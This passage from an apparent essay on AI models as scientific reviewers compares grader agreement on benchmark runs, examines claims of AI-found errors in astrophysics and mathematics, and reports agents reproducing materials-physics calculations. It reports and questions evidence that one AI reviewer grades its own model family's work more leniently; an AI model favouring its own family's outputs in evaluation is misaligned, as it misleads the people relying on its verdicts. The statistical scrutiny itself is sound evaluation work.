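The results of a benchmark with one reviewer also depend on that reviewer's standards. To see how much, You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade runs from the first round of tests by the same criteria GPT-5.6 Sol had used. The table covers only the runs that passed the numerical tests, because the reviewer's verdict decides the outcome only for those.

| | GPT-6 Astra's runs | Claude Opus 5.5's runs |
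|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers passed it | 23 | 36 |
| Only Opus passed it | 3 | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.6 Sol passed it | 2 | 1 |
| Both rejected it | 25 | 22 |
| **Total** | 53 | 67 |
| **Kappa** | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The two reviewers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus, agreed on 58 of the 67 Opus runs, or 87%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of these runs and Opus passed 44. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass a run 36% of the time (37/67 × 44/67) and both reject it 15% of the time (30/67 × 23/67), so they would agree on about 52% of the runs by chance.

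*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.866 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.72

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. A value of 0.72 is fairly high for a judgement about whether research is sound, but it does not measure whether the verdicts are correct.

In eight of the nine disagreements over Opus's runs, only Opus gave a pass. If the two reviewers were equally lenient, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. On Astra's runs the split was three to two. You et al. conclude that Opus is more lenient with work from its own model family, which would fit the finding on medical images that models accept their own wrong answers more readily.

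However, the comparison between the two sets is weak evidence for this. With only 14 disagreements in total, chance would produce a contrast at least this strong, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been too strict with Claude's papers, which would produce the same counts. Experts could settle this by judging the nine disputed runs, but the physicists read only Astra's runs, because Opus delegates work to other agents and its records are harder to follow.

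GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of favouring Astra, which comes from the same company. It passed 25 of Astra's runs, and Opus, the other reviewer, passed 26. Opus's runs had a pass rate of 22% with one reviewer and 27% with the other, higher than Astra's in both cases.

### Nine runs that should have passed

The experts who read Astra's runs concluded that nine of the 143 failures had been wrongly marked as failures. Correcting them raised passes from 25 to 34 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. About 6% of the failures were mistaken, a far lower share than in the Yale audit of closed problems, where few of the rejected answers were the solver's fault. One likely reason is that these tasks are still hard enough to produce many real failures. The task writers had also looked for mistaken failures in trial runs before the benchmark was final.

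One of the nine came from a task about lithium on graphene. The agent had correctly printed a negative *adsorption energy*, the change in energy when an atom sticks to a surface. The grading software used optical character recognition to convert an image of the page into text, and it lost the minus sign. A negative value normally means that the atom binds to the surface and a positive one that it doesn't, so the right answer looked like a serious physical mistake.

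The experts attributed the other eight to the design of the tasks. In one case, the agent's correct program failed because the task specified too large a grid. In another, the task was ambiguous about which convention to use, and the grading penalised the agent for its choice, much as in the Kitaev problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 28 of the 53 Astra runs that had passed the numerical tests. Even if all nine mistaken failures were among them, the experts upheld the other 19, so at least about 68% of its rejections were justified. The experts judged each paper as a whole, including its use of the literature, so this figure does not reflect physics errors alone.

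The reviewer also graded papers and reports by the task authors, which should have been easy to approve. These documents averaged 96.2% on the graded criteria. But that average leaves out the blockers, and three of the 20 documents to which at least one blocker applied failed one. In one of these three tasks, on controlling light for trapping atoms, the experts had also labelled all three of Astra's failures as mistaken. An expert's own paper may fail because the criterion or the reviewer is wrong, or because the paper does not cover everything the task asks for. Still, a 15% rejection rate for reference work is high enough that a single failed blocker is worth checking.

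### 872 alleged errors in astrophysics

Published papers don't come with reference values or criteria for testing a reviewer, so an expert has to judge each objection the reviewer raises. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in the astrophysics literature. He wrote that 150,000 papers had been indexed and 50,000 audited.

In *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026), a computer scientist who works with astronomers, objects to both the scale and the substance of the claims. He points out that the check of about 50,000 papers looked for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 alleged errors come from 659 papers that the model examined in depth, most of them added in a second pass after the 200 most cited. A rate of 1.3 major errors per paper could mean that the field's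 best-known work is full of mistakes, or that the reviewer has a low threshold for calling something an error.

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, checked a few of the objections, all to papers he already knew. The first on the list concerns a 2015 paper that simulates how galaxies build up heavy elements. More massive galaxies contain a larger share of these elements, and this relation changes over cosmic time. The paper states that its simulations match the observed change.

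Astronomers infer the share of heavy elements in a distant galaxy from the brightness of certain colours in its light. They use a conversion formula called a *calibration*, and different calibrations give different values. Claude objected that the match depends on using different calibrations for different cosmic epochs. That would be a reasonable worry, because switching calibrations between epochs can look like a change in the galaxies.

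Torrey judged that "match" was perhaps generous but that the paper had evidence for it, so this was not an error. He also found Claude's proposed correction barely readable and thought it put too much weight on one calibration. The field generally avoids relying on any single calibration because of their known uncertainties. Torrey had co-written a paper critical of the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

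Unlike an objection to a correct calculation, the point about calibrations is one a referee could have raised to ask for more careful wording. It becomes a false alarm when the reviewer lists it as a major error. The precision of such a list therefore depends on where one draws the line between a mistake and a debatable claim. The audit of astrophysics preprints described earlier counted only clearly false objections and found very few, but most of its judges were models.

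Torrey's checks don't establish what share of the 872 objections are correct, because he looked at only a few and didn't choose them at random. They do show that the total can't be read as a count of errors. Expert verdicts on about 100 randomly chosen objections would give the share that are correct to within about 10 percentage points. Handmer does not appear to have answered Durrett's criticism publicly.

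### Five objections, five errors

The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez had a much better experience, which he describes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026). He had AI check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It reported a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. Some of the reports gave counterexamples to published theorems.

One of the five was in a 2023 paper of his own. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem misdescribed certain transformations, but that the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier, which makes this the best-supported of the five.

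Five out of five is compatible with a true precision from about 48% to 100%. The papers weren't a random sample, and Castillo-Ramirez had long doubted the calculation in his own paper. He also says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

Still, there are plausible reasons for the difference from astrophysics. In mathematics, the reviewer found nothing to object to in most papers, whereas in astrophysics Claude averaged more than one major error per paper. Objections in mathematics are also easy to test. If the reviewer says that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can check this in a few minutes. There is no such test for whether a simulation "matches" observations. Physics has objections of both kinds, and those that name a specific equation, limiting case or number are most like the objection to the lemma.

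A reviewer can also raise a correct objection and miss a more basic error. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a valid counterexample to a lemma in a paper, from someone he suspected of using AI. The critic missed that the paper also incorrectly described a key definition on which all the later results depended. The journal's referee apparently missed it too.

Language models can miss most of the real errors in published work. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 83 papers with 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. The models tested are now old, and none found more than about 21% of the errors by reading the papers.

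### Running the calculation again

A reviewer of computational physics can often repeat the calculation. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (April 2026) tried this on 111 published papers that use Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program for calculating the properties of materials from the behaviour of their electrons. For each paper, a new agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 read the text, planned which results to reproduce, ran the calculations and compared its values with the published ones. Each agent had two to four hours.

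Of the 571 published values, the agent matched 75.8% to within 5% and another 7.4% to within 10%, with a median difference of 0.9%. These figures cover only what the agent chose to attempt in the time available, so they don't measure how much of everything in the papers is reproducible.

About 138 values differed by more than 5%, but a difference alone doesn't show which value is wrong. For example, the agent may have used a different approximation for an atom's inner electrons or left out a weak force between layers. A reviewer that reported every mismatch as an error would raise many false alarms.

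The agents had instructions to reproduce the papers, not to criticise them. Even so, they raised 88 substantive criticisms, spread over 47 of the 111 papers:

| When the agent raised the criticism | Number |
|---|---|
| While reading the paper | 3 |
| After a calculation failed | 22 |
| After comparing a successful calculation with the paper | 49 |
| After a further cross-check | 14 |

So 85 of the 88 (97%) came after the agent had run something. Of the three that came from reading, one concerned a corrupted file and another a paper that didn't give the positions of its atoms. The third was an energy of 142 rydbergs (about 1,900 electronvolts) for a molecule sticking to a surface, which is at least a thousand times too large. A simple magnitude check reveals the error.

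The paper's conclusions, that scientific criticism depends on running calculations and that reading alone would have caught problems in only 2 of the 111 papers, are stronger than its experiment can support. An agent told to reproduce a paper has little reason to write down doubts while reading it. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for an ordinary referee's report, it found most of the planted errors. The paper's own second experiment, described below, also shows that the model can raise many objections before it runs anything.

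### How good were the criticisms?

The agents raised these 88 criticisms, which were sorted into categories afterwards, but independent experts did not confirm that the criticisms were valid. One check repeated 12 of the papers on a second machine that shared nothing with the first. The two runs raised overlapping kinds of concern on seven papers, but on two of those the overlap concerned only the agent's own difficulty in getting calculations to converge. That leaves five of 12 papers that both runs criticised in a similar way. Since both runs used the same model, even full agreement would show only that the criticisms were consistent, not that they were correct.

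The evidence for a single criticism can be much stronger. One paper dealt with tungsten disulfide, in which an interaction between the electrons' spin and motion splits one of the energy levels in two. The paper gives the gap between the two resulting levels as 571 millielectronvolts (meV), but the agent calculated 429 meV.

The agent's value for a related material, molybdenum disulfide, served as a control and was within 2% of the paper's. If the agent's method were generally at fault, that value would probably have been off too. The agent could still have made a mistake specific to tungsten, such as describing its inner electrons poorly. But measurements, which the researcher added afterwards, give 400 to 410 meV. The agent's value is about 6% above the midpoint of that range, and the paper's is 41% above it. As the iron calculation showed, a match with experiment can come from errors that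 cancel, so the control and the measurements are more convincing together than either would be alone.

The second experiment examined in depth a 2016 study of transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony. The study had concluded that such transistors could meet industry targets at lengths below 10 nanometres. A person first had to help repair an old simulation program that could fail without reporting an error. A new agent then received the paper and the working programs and had to list its concerns before using any tool. It listed 14, compared with only five under an earlier prompt that described the tools first. Those five were mostly things the tools could easily calculate.

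One concern was that the paper assumes no electrical resistance where the metal contacts meet the transistor. The agent calculated that the design could still meet its target with contact resistances of up to 31, 77 and 125 ohm-micrometres for transistors 5, 6 and 7 nanometres long. The lowest resistance anyone had achieved for a contact to this kind of material was 123 ohm-micrometres, four times the limit at 5 nanometres. None of the 21 concerns in the journal's published peer review was about contact resistance. The study calls the 7-nanometre result robust, although it passes this test by less than 2%.

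Another of the agent's concerns was mistaken. The paper used an approximation known to underestimate the *band gap*, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. The agent expected that a more accurate gap would make the transistor switch off more sharply. When it ran the better calculation, the gap grew by 69%, but the current in the "on" state fell by only 4% and the switching became about 11% less sharp, largely because the transistor's gate setting offset much of the change. The agent recorded that its expectation had been wrong. A reviewer that had only read the paper could have raised the same objection and supported it with a textbook argument.
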